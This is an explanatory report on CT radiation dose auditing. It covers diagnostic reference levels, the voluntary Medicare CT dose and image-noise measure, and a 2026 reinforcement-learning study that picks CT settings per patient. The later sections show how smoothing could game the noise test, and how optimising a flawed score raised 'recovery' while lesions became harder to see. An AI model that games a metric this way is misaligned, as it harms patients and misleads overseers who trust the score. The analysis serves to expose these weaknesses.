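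Publication 135 uses medians because a few extreme readings can distort a mean. If five patients receive 6, 8, 9, 11 and 41 mGy, the mean is 15 mGy and the median is 9 mGy. The median is a steadier measure of routine practice, but it doesn't show that one patient received 41 mGy.

The table gives the median CTDIvol, in milligray, for abdominal CT at each of ten invented hospitals in two surveys. With ten hospitals, the 75th percentile is the middle of the five highest values.

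| Invented hospital | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | DRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 13 | 18 | 10 |
| Second survey | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

In the first survey, hospitals I and J exceed the DRL of 10 mGy. They investigate, find outdated protocols, and cut their medians to 9 and 8 mGy. In the second survey, the DRL drops to 9 mGy, and hospitals G and H exceed it although they have changed nothing. Each round can therefore give a new group of hospitals a reason to review their doses. But if I and J had stopped at exactly 10 mGy, the DRL would have stayed at 10, because it falls only when hospitals cut their medians below the current level.

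### An advisory number and a compulsory audit

A large patient may properly receive several times the DRL, and a slim one can receive too much while staying under it. Publication 135 therefore rules out using DRLs as limits for individual patients. It calls the DRL a supplement to professional judgement, not a dividing line between good and bad practice. The phrase "consistently exceeded" means that most of the sampled patients received more than the DRL, regardless of how long this has been going on.

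The audit is also supposed to find doses that are too low. Hospital A, at 5 mGy, may have excellent equipment or may be producing scans too noisy to read, and the median doesn't show which. Publication 135 recommends that hospitals with unusually low doses examine image quality first, and states that the right correction is sometimes a higher dose.

The numbers are advisory, but the law can make the audit compulsory. UK regulations from 2017 require employers to establish DRLs, make them available to equipment operators, and carry out a review if doses consistently exceed them, according to the Society of Radiographers' *Radiation regulations*. Australia requires a comparison with DRLs at least once a year, according to *Diagnostic reference levels* from ARPANSA, the country's radiation protection agency. Clinics there must also make the comparison to qualify for Medicare rebates, according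 to *National diagnostic reference levels* (2022).

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) publishes the British values. The table lists the CT values from UKHSA's *National Diagnostic Reference Levels (NDRLs) from 8 July 2025* (2025) alongside lower percentiles of the same hospital data from UKHSA's *Doses from computed tomography (CT) exams in the UK*. All values are CTDIvol in milligray.

| CT examination and reason | 25th percentile | Median | DRL |
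|---|---|---|---|
| Head, acute stroke | 36 | 41 | 47 |
| Neck bones, fracture | 8.4 | 13 | 16 |
| Chest, lung cancer | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Abdomen and pelvis, abscess | 6.5 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Kidneys, ureters and bladder, stones | 3.4 | 4.7 | 6.3 |

For ordinary X-rays, the UK uses dose-area product, which is the dose multiplied by the area of the beam. The 2025 value is 0.077 Gy·cm² for a standard chest image and 1.6 Gy·cm² for a pelvis, about 21 times as much. In December 2025, UKHSA added values for the cone-beam CT scans that check a patient's position before radiotherapy, according to the update history of its *Diagnostic radiology* (2016).

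Hospitals can also set local DRLs, which are often stricter than the national ones. Paul Strickland Scanner Centre's *PSSC CT Dose Audit 2026* (2026) compares the median doses from one scanner with the national values and the levels the centre set at its previous audit.

### Falling doses and their possible causes

UK doses for X-rays and fluoroscopy have fallen over decades of national surveys. Reference doses in the 2000 review by the National Radiological Protection Board, UKHSA's predecessor, were about 20% lower than in 1995 and about half those of the mid-1980s (NRPB, 2002). According to UKHSA's *Patient doses from radiographic and simple fluoroscopic X-ray imaging procedures*, the 75th-percentile dose fell by another 16% by 2005 and 10% by 2010. Between 2010 and 2019, it fell by 13% for single X-ray images and 35% for complete examinations and procedures.

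American CT doses have fallen too. *New Study Shows Substantial Decline in CT Radiation Dosing for Adults* (Hall, 2026) describes research by Kanal and colleagues on 5.2 million examinations from 2025. Across ten common types of scan, DRLs were 21.8% lower than in 2014, while the median, or "achievable dose", was 9.3% lower, so high-dose facilities had moved closer to the rest. An audit aimed at the top quarter should have that effect, but so would new scanners at the hospitals that had the oldest ones. The DRL fell by 31.2% for chest scans with contrast but only 3.5% for brain scans without it.

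None of these surveys had a comparison group of hospitals without DRLs, so they can't show how much of the fall came from auditing. Changes in equipment are the main rival explanation. In the 2019 UK survey, median doses averaged 18% lower with direct digital detectors than with computed radiography. About three quarters of CT protocols used iterative reconstruction, a way of computing the image that reduces noise and was fairly new in 2011. For lung cancer scans, the 75th-percentile dose-length product was 258 mGy·cm with this technique and 349 mGy·cm without it.

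Mahesh, a radiology professor at Johns Hopkins, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that a community hospital can cut doses by 20 to 30% just by switching on dose modulation, the part of automatic exposure control (AEC) that varies the current. Auditing may contribute to that reduction, because a poor audit result may prompt someone to switch modulation on.

Part of the fall is arithmetic. Until 2019, the UK surveys used each machine's mean dose, and then they changed to the median. The new values for single X-ray images were about 30% below the old ones. Changing to medians lowers such values by about 16% on average, and the like-for-like fall was 13%. Together these give

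0.84 × 0.87 ≈ 0.73

or a fall of 27%, so roughly half of the apparent improvement came from the new method. The patients may have changed as well. UKHSA suggests that doctors now send many complex cases for CT or MRI, which leaves fewer X-ray examinations that need a long series of images.

UK hospitals widely used CT reference values from a 2003 survey, but by 2011 the 75th-percentile dose-length products had still risen by 5 to 90%, depending on the examination. CTDIvol had stayed within 10% of its earlier level. Dose-length product also depends on the length scanned, so hospitals must mostly have been scanning longer stretches of the body or scanning them more than once. For the abdomen and pelvis on multi-slice scanners, the 75th-percentile dose-length product rose from 559 mGy·cm in 2003 to 745 in 2011, then fell to 621 in 2019, still 11% above the 2003 value.

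The evidence is consistent with audits helping hospitals find and correct high doses, as one did in Madrid after the change from film. It doesn't show that DRLs caused the whole national decline, and the CT figures show that doses can rise for years while audits continue.

### Patients a passing median can hide

Suppose a hospital gives 80 of its 100 abdominal CT patients 9 mGy each. The other 20 are slim enough to need only 4.5 mGy, but a faulty protocol gives them 18 mGy. The hospital's median dose is 9 mGy, so it passes against the UK reference level of 10 mGy. The median would still be 9 mGy if those 20 patients had each received 180 mGy. As long as a badly served group makes up less than half the sample, its doses can rise without limit without changing the median. A learned policy that chose well for average patients and badly for slim ones could pass in the same way.

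If an audit had pooled Cedars-Sinai's roughly 15 perfusion scans a month with, say, 485 ordinary head scans, the perfusion scans would have made up 3% of the sample and hardly moved the median. An audit of perfusion scans alone would have revealed the overdose immediately, provided there was a reference value to compare the doses with. The UK list from July 2025 has a DRL for a stroke patient's ordinary head scan but none for a perfusion scan.

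Restricting the sample by weight excludes some patients from the audit. For example, a hospital might scan every abdomen with the same fixed current and have a median of 9 mGy. If exposure must double for each extra 4 cm of diameter, a patient 8 cm thinner than average gets four times the necessary dose, while a patient 8 cm thicker gets a quarter of the dose they need, which doubles the noise. The audit misses both patients if they fall outside the 60 to 80 kg range.

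That example is extreme for adult body scans, since 98% of the UK's abdominal protocols used AEC in 2019. But only 77% of head protocols and 33% of sinus protocols did, and AEC can be set to a bad target. Large surveys without weight limits include these patients, but the median doesn't show their individual doses.

Surveys can exclude scans with unusual settings as well as patients of unusual size. *Establishing Local Diagnostic Reference Levels (DRLs) for Adult Computed Tomography*, a survey of hospitals in the United Arab Emirates, left out examinations in which the operator had manually overridden AEC or chosen non-standard voltage or current. Excluding these scans makes the hospitals easier to compare, but it also removes the scans where an operator's mistake was most likely.

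### When every hospital drifts, and when the data are old

A DRL describes common practice, so it changes when common practice does. If all ten invented hospitals raised their doses by half, the DRL would rise from 10 to 15 mGy at the next survey, and hospitals I and J would still be the only ones above it. Comparing doses with the old DRL would reveal exposure creep across a whole country, but only until a new survey replaced that DRL.

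National DRLs also differ more than patients' needs are likely to. UKHSA's CT report compares head-scan DRLs of 47 mGy in the UK, 57 in the US, 60 in Germany and 82 in Canada. A hospital with a median of 65 mGy would have to investigate in the UK, the US or Germany, but would pass in Canada. For children, *Diagnostic reference levels for indication based CT categories* (2025) found that DRLs for chest and abdominal scans were about twice as high in the US as in Europe. These comparisons show how much a hospital's result depends on the doses other hospitals in its country use, but they don't establish which country's images are good enough.

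DRLs also go out of date. The UK's radiography DRLs adopted in 2025 rest on images from 2017 to 2019. The same list still includes values for children's barium swallows from a 2010 review, which used data from 2006 to 2010, according to *Radiographic and fluoroscopic X rays patient doses* (2012). The UK reviews each value within five years of publication, but under the procedure in UKHSA's *National Diagnostic Reference Levels (NDRLs)* (2022), the responsible working party may keep the old value if nobody can run a new survey. An old DRL is usually too high once equipment has improved, so hospitals can pass without making full use of their new machines' ability to reduce dose.

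Local audits have a shorter delay, but many patients can still be affected during it. Publication 135 recommends surveying CT doses every year and ordinary radiography about every three years, unless a registry collects the data continuously. If a faulty CT protocol were introduced just after a yearly audit and used on 15 patients a month, 180 people would be scanned with it before the next audit.

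Passing can also make a hospital complacent. *Development of image quality related reference doses called acceptable quality doses (AQD)* criticises the tendency to treat a DRL as a "speed limit" and assume that any dose below it is optimised. A UK hospital with a median of 8.4 mGy for lung cancer scans would pass against the DRL of 8.5 mGy, even though its median would be 40% above the national one and a quarter of the scanners in the survey used 4.6 mGy or less.

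### A second mark and narrower comparisons

Publication 135 adds a second mark to counter complacency, the median of the national distribution. In the first invented survey this is 8.5 mGy, so hospitals F, G and H, which all pass the DRL, can see that they have room to improve. A hospital below the national median should concentrate on image quality instead of cutting its dose further. ARPANSA's *Australian Adult (15+ years) MDCT DRLs* also publishes the 25th percentile and reminds facilities below it to make sure their images are good enough. These marks make better use of the survey, but like the DRL, they shift as common practice changes.

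A hospital's overall median can hide unusual doses to small or large patients, so some DRLs are set separately by body size. In the US, Kanal's group used 1.3 million examinations from 2014 to set DRLs by patient size, according to AuntMinnie's *Researchers establish dose levels for common CT exams*. For the neck and body, the group measured size by water-equivalent diameter, which is the diameter of a cylinder of water that would absorb as much of the X-ray beam as the patient does. Children need size-specific values most. The UK's DRL for a child's chest CT rises almost ninefold, from 0.44 mGy below 5 kg to 3.8 mGy at 50 to 80 kg.

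Narrower groups also contain fewer patients. UKHSA warns that its values for the lightest and heaviest of these children come from smaller samples than usual and should be used with care. A small hospital may not scan 20 children in one weight band in a year, so its median for that band could reflect a few unusual patients more than its protocol.

DRLs set for each clinical question catch a different error, which is using a higher-dose protocol than the question requires. A scan for kidney stones can use less radiation than one for an abscess because stones stand out clearly, and the UK DRLs are 6.3 mGy for stones and 10 mGy for an abscess. If a hospital used its abscess protocol for everyone and had a median of 9 mGy, it would pass an audit of all abdominal scans together but exceed the DRL for kidney stones.

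*International survey in four European countries on diagnostic reference levels* describes a scheme that also accounts for technique, such as perfusion scanning, so scans like those at Cedars-Sinai would have their own reference level. The UK already ties its CT values to clinical questions but hasn't done so for plain X-rays. For children, the 2025 registry study developed values for 14 broad categories of scan. Doses varied more between categories than within them, which supports giving each category its own value.

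Automated data collection makes finer comparisons practical. The UK's 2019 CT survey covered 769,761 patients, about 16 times as many as the previous survey, partly because dose-monitoring software had made large samples easier to collect. With continuous records, a hospital can check for trends every month instead of waiting for a yearly sample. It can also check the highest doses in each patient size group, for instance, as well as the median.

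The same change has made patients' weight harder to find, because software gathers doses from systems that often don't record it. The share of UK radiography readings that included weight fell from about 70% in the 2000 survey to 0.6% in 2019. For CT, software can partly make up for this by estimating the patient's size from the scan. In UKHSA's preliminary survey, 24% of respondents could automatically supply water-equivalent diameter, a measure of patient size, compared with 7% for weight.

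A larger sample of doses doesn't show whether the images are good enough to use. Publication 135 makes image quality the highest priority and requires hospitals to evaluate it as part of the audit. Without that check, a hospital that lowered every dose until its images were useless would do very well in an automated comparison.

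## The US measure that scores each CT scan for dose and image noise

A hospital's median dose can be acceptable even when a minority of patients are badly served, and it doesn't show whether scans are readable. A quality measure in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, addresses both problems by checking the dose and image noise of each scan. A scan fails if either is too high for that type of examination. The hospital reports the percentage of scans that fail, so a lower score is better.

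The measure is called "Excessive Radiation Dose or Inadequate Image Quality for Diagnostic Computed Tomography (CT) in Adults". The University of California San Francisco (UCSF) developed it, and Alara Imaging, which makes software for calculating it, maintains it, according to the specification *Excessive Radiation Dose or Inadequate Image Quality for Diagnostic Computed Tomography* on the eCQI Resource Center, the federal website for electronic quality measures. The measure has separate versions for hospital inpatients, hospital outpatients and individual clinicians.

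### From one scan to a yearly score

Hospitals need extra software to convert their radiology records into the values that the measure uses, as UCSF's *Measure Specifications* explains. The calculation has five steps:

1. The software assigns the scan to a category based on the part of the body and the clinical reason for the scan. There are 18 categories, according to Radiology Business' *Medicare proposal eliminates plan to make CT radiation-related quality measure mandatory*.
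2. It takes the dose-length product for the examination and adjusts it for the patient's size.
3. It measures the noise in the image.
4. It compares the adjusted dose and the noise with the two thresholds for that category. Exceeding either one makes the scan fail.
5. At the end of the year, it divides the number of failed scans by the number of eligible scans.

Noise measurements use Hounsfield units (HU), the CT brightness scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. A common automated method calculates how much the values vary within a small patch around each point of soft tissue, then takes the most frequent result as the noise level. Patches that cross the edge of an organ vary for anatomical reasons, but they are too few and too different from one another to determine the most frequent result.

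The table shows four invented scans in a category with a dose threshold of 700 mGy·cm and a noise threshold of 25 HU. The size adjustment uses the 4 cm doubling rule, with 30 cm as the reference size. The real measure has its own thresholds and size correction.

| Invented scan | Patient diameter | Recorded dose (mGy·cm) | Adjusted dose (mGy·cm) | Noise (HU) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 cm | 600 | 600 | 15 | Pass |
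| B | 34 cm | 1,000 | 500 | 16 | Pass |
| C | 26 cm | 500 | 1,000 | 12 | Fail, dose |
| D | 30 cm | 200 | 200 | 26 | Fail, noise |

The hospital's score is 50%. Scan C fails even though its recorded dose is half that of scan B, because C's patient was much thinner and needed far less. A fixed alert at 700 mGy·cm would have done the opposite, flagging B and letting C through. Because the dose covers the whole examination, the measure can also catch several acceptable scans that add up to an excessive total, which the scanners in Dubai missed.

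*An introduction to key performance indicators for medical physicists* recommends a simpler check, which flags any scan whose CTDIvol is above AAPM's notification value or below a minimum that the hospital chooses. This check treats a low dose as a warning of poor image quality, whereas the Medicare measure uses noise measured in the image itself. Most dose-monitoring software still records only radiation, according to *Making CT Dose Monitoring Meaningful*, which argues that hospitals can't judge an examination without also assessing image quality.

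### Still voluntary in late 2026

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, opened voluntary reporting in January 2025 and planned to make the outpatient version compulsory in 2027. It dropped that deadline in November 2025. *CMS releases 2026 HOPPS final rule* (Jafari, 2025) quotes a passage in which CMS said it still intended to propose a new date at "the next feasible opportunity", which it expected to be the 2027 outpatient rule.

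The proposed rule, released in July 2026, set no date for mandatory reporting. A summary by the California Hospital Association (2026) lists the measure as voluntary for every payment year from 2028 to 2032. CMS issued the final rule in early November (Muoio, 2026). Agencies generally can't impose a requirement in a final rule without proposing it first, so outpatient reporting remains voluntary.

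Inpatient reporting is optional too. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) lists several electronic measures that will become compulsory, but not this one. Clinicians can choose the measure through at least the 2027 performance period, according to the eCQI Resource Center.

Even a compulsory outpatient measure would put only limited pressure on hospitals to lower their failure rates. CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026) describes a programme in which a hospital loses 2 percentage points of its annual payment increase if it doesn't submit required data. A hospital that reports a 60% failure rate keeps the full increase, although CMS publishes the data and a bad result could embarrass the hospital.

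### Thresholds and feedback

UCSF describes the thresholds as evidence-based and ties them to the clinical reason for the scan, but their value depends on the kind of evidence. If a dose threshold comes from the doses hospitals already use, it may be higher than patients need, as a diagnostic reference level can be. If a noise threshold comes from radiologists' opinions of images, it reflects how much noise they will accept and doesn't show whether they would find a tumour at that noise level.

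The measure also relies on hospitals acting on their scores. Feedback lowered X-ray exposures at Harborview and Cedars-Sinai, but staff there received monthly reports and direct advice. A yearly failure rate is much less useful for finding out why scans fail, so it may bring a smaller improvement.

### Is noise a good enough test?

Supporters of the measure point to how much doses vary. Some patients get high doses with no diagnostic benefit, and hospitals can correct this through audit and feedback, according to an October 2024 implementation summary from the eCQI Resource Center. Without a measurement, nobody may notice the excess for years, as happened with exposure creep. Critics can accept that doses vary but dispute how much the variation matters, which is the issue in McCollough's objection to predicting cancers from tiny risks.

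The scientific dispute is mostly about whether noise shows how useful an image is. An image with little noise can still be useless because the patient moved, the injected dye arrived late, or the reconstruction blurred small details. A noisy image can be good enough for some tasks, such as finding a large kidney stone. Measured noise also depends on how the scanner reconstructs the image. For example, thicker slices have less noise at the same dose.

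The case for the noise threshold is reasonable if a hospital changes only the dose, but much weaker if it also changes the reconstruction, because noise can then fall while the image gets worse. Supporters can argue that the threshold is only meant to stop hospitals from lowering doses until their images become unreadable, which doesn't require detecting every bad image. A yearly score also needs a test that software can apply to every scan, because radiologists can't rate millions of images by hand.

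The category assigned to a scan can also be wrong, because software has to infer the reason for the scan from codes in the patient's record, which may not include what the radiologist knew. A kidney-stone scan placed in the routine abdominal category can pass with more radiation than it needed. A scan for a subtle tumour fails despite a justified dose if the software puts it in a category with too low a dose limit.

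Broad categories reduce these errors because the software has to distinguish only a few levels of need for each part of the body. Random errors also matter less in a score based on thousands of scans. But a cancer hospital may have many patients whose codes understate the image quality they need. Those errors would all raise its failure rate, which would make a comparison with a general hospital's score misleading.

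The burden of reporting has been the most important objection in practice. AAPM's *CMS Proposes Voluntary Reporting of the Excessive Radiation Quality Measure* attributes the policy change to continued concern about the complex interfaces hospitals would need. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also cites limited infrastructure and resources at hospitals and imaging facilities, and it supports continued voluntary reporting.

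CMS clarified in January 2025 that hospitals and clinicians may use any vendor's software that meets the requirements, not just software from the company that maintains the measure. Hospitals still have to connect the software to their scanners and patient records. In its final rule, CMS told hospitals to use the voluntary period to solve the remaining technical and data-submission problems.

### How to pass with worse scans

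The invented thresholds in the table leave a wide range of acceptable doses. For an average patient, 600 mGy·cm gives a noise of 15 HU. Noise rises as dose falls, and it reaches the threshold of 25 HU at

600 × (15/25)² = 216 mGy·cm

Any dose from 216 to 700 mGy·cm therefore passes. A hospital that gave its average patients 400 mGy·cm could raise the dose by 75% without changing its score. Training an AI system only to minimise the failure rate would not reward it for choosing 400 mGy·cm over 700.

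Smoothing the image lets a scan pass at a lower dose. Suppose the hospital cuts the dose from 600 to 150 mGy·cm, which doubles the noise to 30 HU and makes the scan fail. The hospital then replaces each point in the image with the average of a two-by-two block. If the noise in neighbouring points is independent, averaging four of them halves it to 15 HU. The scan now passes with the same noise as scan A and a quarter of the dose.

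A small detail pays for that improvement. If a speck fills one point and is 100 HU brighter than its surroundings, averaging reduces the difference to 25 HU:

| Invented image | Noise (HU) | Brightness of speck above surroundings (HU) | Brightness divided by noise | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 15 | 100 | 6.7 | Pass |
| Quarter dose | 30 | 100 | 3.3 | Fail |
| Quarter dose, smoothed | 15 | 25 | 1.7 | Pass |

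Smoothing has made a failing scan pass while making the speck harder to see. In real CT images, noise is correlated between neighbouring points, so filters give less tidy results. Averaging also degrades large objects much less than small ones, and mild smoothing can help a radiologist see the large ones. Modern reconstruction methods try to remove noise while preserving edges, but measuring the noise doesn't show whether they have preserved the lesion.

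There seems to be no published case of a hospital smoothing its images to pass this measure. Hospitals have had little reason to try, because reporting is voluntary and their payments don't depend on the failure rate. But a hospital could also smooth its images in good faith, by cutting doses to protect patients and using noise-reducing reconstruction to keep the images smooth. Its score might then improve even if small lesions became harder to see.

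Measuring sharpness as well as noise would expose the crude filter in the example. A detectability index (d'), which estimates how visible a particular lesion is, comes closer to what matters, but someone has to choose the lesion. Radiologists could also review a sample of scans that passed, especially after a change in reconstruction.

Overdoses in a rare type of examination can have little effect on a hospital's overall failure rate. The measure would count every overdose in a group like the perfusion patients at Cedars-Sinai, as long as the scans were eligible and in the right category. But 15 such scans a month, or 180 a year, would add at most 0.6 percentage points to the failure rate of a hospital with 30,000 eligible scans a year. Each would count as one failure, whether it exceeded the threshold by 1% or eightfold. To find the problem, the hospital would have to examine failures by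 protocol and by how far they exceeded the threshold.

Outside checks on the data are also limited. In July 2026, CMS proposed to compare hospitals' electronic outpatient reports with patients' medical records, using up to 32 cases per measure and requiring at least 75% agreement. According to the California Hospital Association, the CT measure would not be eligible for this check while it stays voluntary. If it became eligible, the check might catch a wrong category or an incorrect dose, but it would not catch a smoothed image whose noise the hospital had reported accurately.

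## A reinforcement-learning policy that picks CT settings for each patient

Smoothing an image can help it pass a noise test but hide a small lesion, so a system that chooses CT settings needs a better target than low noise. One candidate is the detectability index (d'), a measure of lesion visibility. In *Task-Based CT Protocol Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning and Virtual Imaging Trials*, Zou, Fenwick and colleagues (2026) combined d' and dose into a score, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to find the settings with the highest score for each patient. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts towards those with higher rewards.

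Such a policy can fail to pick the highest-scoring settings, or the score itself can rank bad settings above better ones. The researchers computed the score of every available protocol for each test patient, so we can tell these errors apart, and their results contain both.

### Simulated patients and a fixed list of protocols

Because nobody could scan a real person hundreds of times to compare settings, Zou and colleagues used 63 computer models of human bodies, with body mass indexes (BMI) from 15.5 to 38.8, and placed one to six lesions in each liver. They simulated the CT scans on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

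Each protocol combined a tube voltage of 100, 120 or 140 kV, a tube current-time product of 25, 80 or 150 mAs, one of 13 reconstruction filters that make the image sharper or smoother, one of two slice thicknesses, and one of two pixel sizes. That gives 3 × 3 × 13 × 2 × 2 = 468 protocols. The list also acts as a hard limit, because the policy can only pick from it and so can't set more than 150 mAs, however badly the training goes.

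The team trained the policy on 51 of the models and tested it on the other 12. They simulated 86% of the training combinations and estimated d' for the rest with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For the 12 test patients, they simulated all 468 protocols.

The policy's only information about a new patient comes from the positioning image. An image-recognition network trained on ordinary photographs turns this image into 768 numbers. Further processing, fitted to how d' varied between protocols in the training patients, reduces them to six.

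### Visibility minus a charge for dose

Hospitals routinely measure noise and sharpness, but according to *Automated measurement of detectability index in CT imaging*, these figures do not directly track how detectable a low-contrast lesion is. The detectability index combines them with a description of the lesion:

d'² = [∬ |W|² MTF² du dv]² / ∬ |W|² MTF² NPS du dv

W describes the lesion's size and contrast, MTF describes how sharply the image reproduces detail, and NPS describes the noise, each at the spatial frequencies u and v. Blurring an image lowers the sharpness terms as well as the noise term, so a hospital can't improve d' by smoothing away the lesion. Nobody knows before a scan which lesions a patient has, so Zou and colleagues calculated d' for the same hypothetical lesion in everyone, a sphere 4.2 mm across with a contrast of 43.8 HU.

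Under standard assumptions, d' converts to the probability that an observer shown two images will pick the one that contains the lesion. The probability is 50% at a d' of 0, about 80% at 1.2 and about 91% at 1.9. *Optimization of hypovascular liver lesion detectability in dual-energy CT using deep learning* (Gulizia, Dromain and colleagues, 2026) describes the range from 1.2 to 1.9 as good and anything higher as excellent.

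The policy's reward is

J = d'/d'max − λ (D − 25)/125, with λ = 0.18

Here D is the mAs value, which stands in for dose, and d'max is the highest d' in the training data. The weight λ sets how much dose counts against visibility. With λ at 0.18, the dose penalty is 0 at 25 mAs, 0.079 at 80 mAs and 0.18 at 150 mAs. Zou and colleagues tried weights from 0.14 to 0.20 on the training patients. As the weight rose, the average mAs of the best protocols fell from 127 to 95 and their average d' fell from 4.05 to 3.59. They call 0.18 a balanced operating point and do not present it as a clinical optimum.

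### How the policy learns and chooses

The training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy assigns a probability to every protocol, given the patient's six numbers. In each training run, it picks eight protocols in a row for one patient and receives J for each. PPO then raises the probability of choices that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse.

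A few lucky results could push such a policy far in the wrong direction, so PPO limits each update. It compares the new probability of a choice with the old one and gives no extra credit once the ratio leaves a narrow band. Wang, Pelt and colleagues (2026) describe this mechanism in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Angle Selection and Dose Allocation*, where they used it for a different CT problem. Zou and colleagues set the band at 20% either way. If the policy picked a protocol 30% of the time and it turned out well, one update gains nothing from raising that probability beyond 36%. Training lasted 100,000 picks, or about 245 runs of eight picks for each training patient.

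For a new patient, the policy generates 32 runs, which contain about 15 different protocols on average. The random forest predicts d' for each protocol, and the system calculates J. The system can then take the top-ranked protocol, or it can simulate up to eight of the highest-ranked ones on a model of the patient and take the one with the highest true J.

### Against a fixed protocol and a size rule

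Zou and colleagues report recovery, which is the J of the chosen protocol divided by the J of the best of the 468.

| Method | Recovery on 12 test patients |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 31.0% |
| Learned policy without the positioning image | 79.0% |
| One fixed protocol, the best on average in training | 81.6% |
| Size-based rule, imitating automatic exposure control (AEC) | 82.6% |
| Protocol that suited training patients of similar size | 84.4% |
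| Random forest scoring all 468 protocols | 86.4% |
| Learned policy, no simulation of the patient | 89.7% |
| Learned policy, up to eight simulations | 98.2% |

Without simulation, the policy's lead of 8.1 percentage points over the fixed protocol was not statistically significant (P = 0.25, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in four). With two simulations per patient, the lead became significant, although average recovery rose only to 90.5%. The study had too few patients to support firm conclusions, since such a small gain was enough to make the lead significant.

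The random forest came close to the policy when it scored the whole list by itself, so most of the benefit may come from predicting d' well rather than from reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues prefer their method because a modern scanner has far more than 468 possible combinations, too many to score one by one. They add that the policy filters out terrible protocols before the random forest can pick one by mistake. The worst candidate the policy proposed scored 44.5% of the best protocol's score, while some protocols on the full list scored as low as −23.9%.

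The 98.2% figure will be harder to achieve in a hospital, so 89.7% is more realistic for now. Simulating a scan requires a three-dimensional model of the patient's body, which usually comes from the CT scan itself. *End2end-ALARA* (Tao and Lin, 2025) mentions neural networks that estimate a three-dimensional body from positioning images, but any errors in that estimate would carry over into the simulations.

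### A normal average with large patients badly served

Without simulation, recovery averaged 97.0% for the six smallest patients and 75.3% for the six largest. The three largest patients had the three lowest recoveries. Recovery tended to be lower for larger patients (correlation of −0.83), and the researchers found no significant link between recovery and how unusual the patient's best protocol was.

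The average tube current does not show this, since the policy's choices averaged 99 mAs and the best protocols averaged 107 mAs. These are the results for five of the 12 patients, numbered as in the study. Values with simulation are averages over five separately trained policies.

| Patient | Best J: mAs and d' | Policy, no simulation: mAs and d' | Recovery | Policy, eight simulations: mAs and d' | Recovery |
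|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pt152 | 150; 7.93 | 150; 7.92 | 99.9% | 150; 7.92 | 99.9% |
| pt157 | 150; 4.58 | 80; 2.70 | 70.2% | 136; 4.34 | 99.1% |
| pt200 | 150; 3.73 | 80; 1.85 | 55.8% | 136; 3.39 | 93.2% |
| pt154 | 25; 1.52 | 80; 2.07 | 80.1% | 36; 1.63 | 96.0% |
| pt163 | 25; 0.88 | 80; 1.37 | 58.4% | 25; 0.82 | 92.9% |

The policy usually gave 80 mAs to nine of the 12 patients, including the three largest. According to J, the best setting was 150 mAs for four of those nine and 25 mAs for three. The average setting differs from the optimum by only 8 mAs because the shortfalls and excesses partly cancel, but the typical choice is off by about 37 mAs. An audit based on medians would show 80 mAs, which is not high enough to prompt an investigation.

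The policy's clearest failure was pt200, where 80 mAs gave a d' of 1.85, about half the 3.73 available at 150 mAs. By the conversion above, this lowers the chance of telling the image with the lesion from the one without it from over 99% to about 90%. An alert for high doses could not catch this failure, because the dose was too low.

With simulation, the policy usually chose the best protocol on the list for pt200. That protocol must already have been among the policy's leading candidates, but the random forest had ranked it too low. Eight simulations narrowed the gap between the large and small patients from 21.7 to 3.8 percentage points.

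The researchers did not establish why large patients fared worse, but a shortage of examples is one plausible reason. If BMI in the group follows a bell curve, only three or four of the 51 training patients had a BMI above 35. *AI-Driven Prediction of Chest CT Radiation Doses*, a study of models trained on real records from one hospital, also reports few patients at either extreme of BMI and therefore uncertain results for them.

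Even the headline recovery figure may give large losses too little weight. Zou and colleagues sum J over all patients before dividing, because patients with a tiny best score would otherwise make the average unstable. But this counts pt152 nearly seven times as heavily as pt163. With equal weights, average recovery without simulation falls from 89.7% to 86.1%.

### The same current for everyone

Zou and colleagues also trained a version of the policy without the positioning image. It could no longer distinguish between patients, so it gave them all the same protocol, at 150 mAs. That is 40% more than the average of the best protocols and six times the best value for three of the patients. Recovery fell by 10.7 percentage points (P = 0.02), to slightly below that of the fixed protocol.

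A missing input therefore led to the highest available current for every patient, which was still within the allowed range. The experiment doesn't show how the ordinary policy would respond to a corrupted positioning image, since that policy was trained only with good images. Real positioning images vary more than simulated ones. The patient's position affects the dose that AEC sets, and according to *Effects of Scout Direction, Off-Centering, and Scout Imaging Parameters on Radiation Dose*, so do the direction from which the scanner takes the image and the settings it uses. A learned policy that relies on the same image could inherit these errors.

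### When the highest score is the wrong choice

For pt200, the score was right and the policy missed the best protocol. For pt163, the best protocol according to J is itself questionable.

The study's recoveries imply a value for d'max. At 80 mAs, pt163 recovered 58.4% of the best score, so

1.37/d'max − 0.079 = 0.584 × 0.88/d'max

This gives a d'max of about 10.8, and the other patients' results give similar values. It is an inference from rounded figures. Going from 25 to 80 mAs costs 0.079 points of J, so the extra current pays for itself only if d' rises by at least

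0.079 × 10.8 ≈ 0.86

For pt163, d' rises from 0.88 at 25 mAs to 1.37 at 80 mAs. J is therefore 0.081 at 25 mAs and only 0.048 at 80 mAs, so the 25 mAs protocol scores higher even though the lesion is harder to detect. The observer's chance of picking the right image is about 73% at 25 mAs and 83% at 80 mAs.

Better optimisation widens the gap between recovery and lesion visibility. When the system could simulate eight protocols for pt163, recovery rose from 58.4% to 92.9%, but d' fell from 1.37 to 0.82, meaning the lesion became harder to see. Anyone monitoring only recovery would have recorded a large improvement. Recovery also rose for pt154 as the lesion became harder to see.

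More training patients or simulations can correct an error in the policy by bringing its choices closer to the highest-scoring settings, but they can't correct an error in the objective. A weak policy may even protect patients from a flawed objective by accident, as this one did for pt163.

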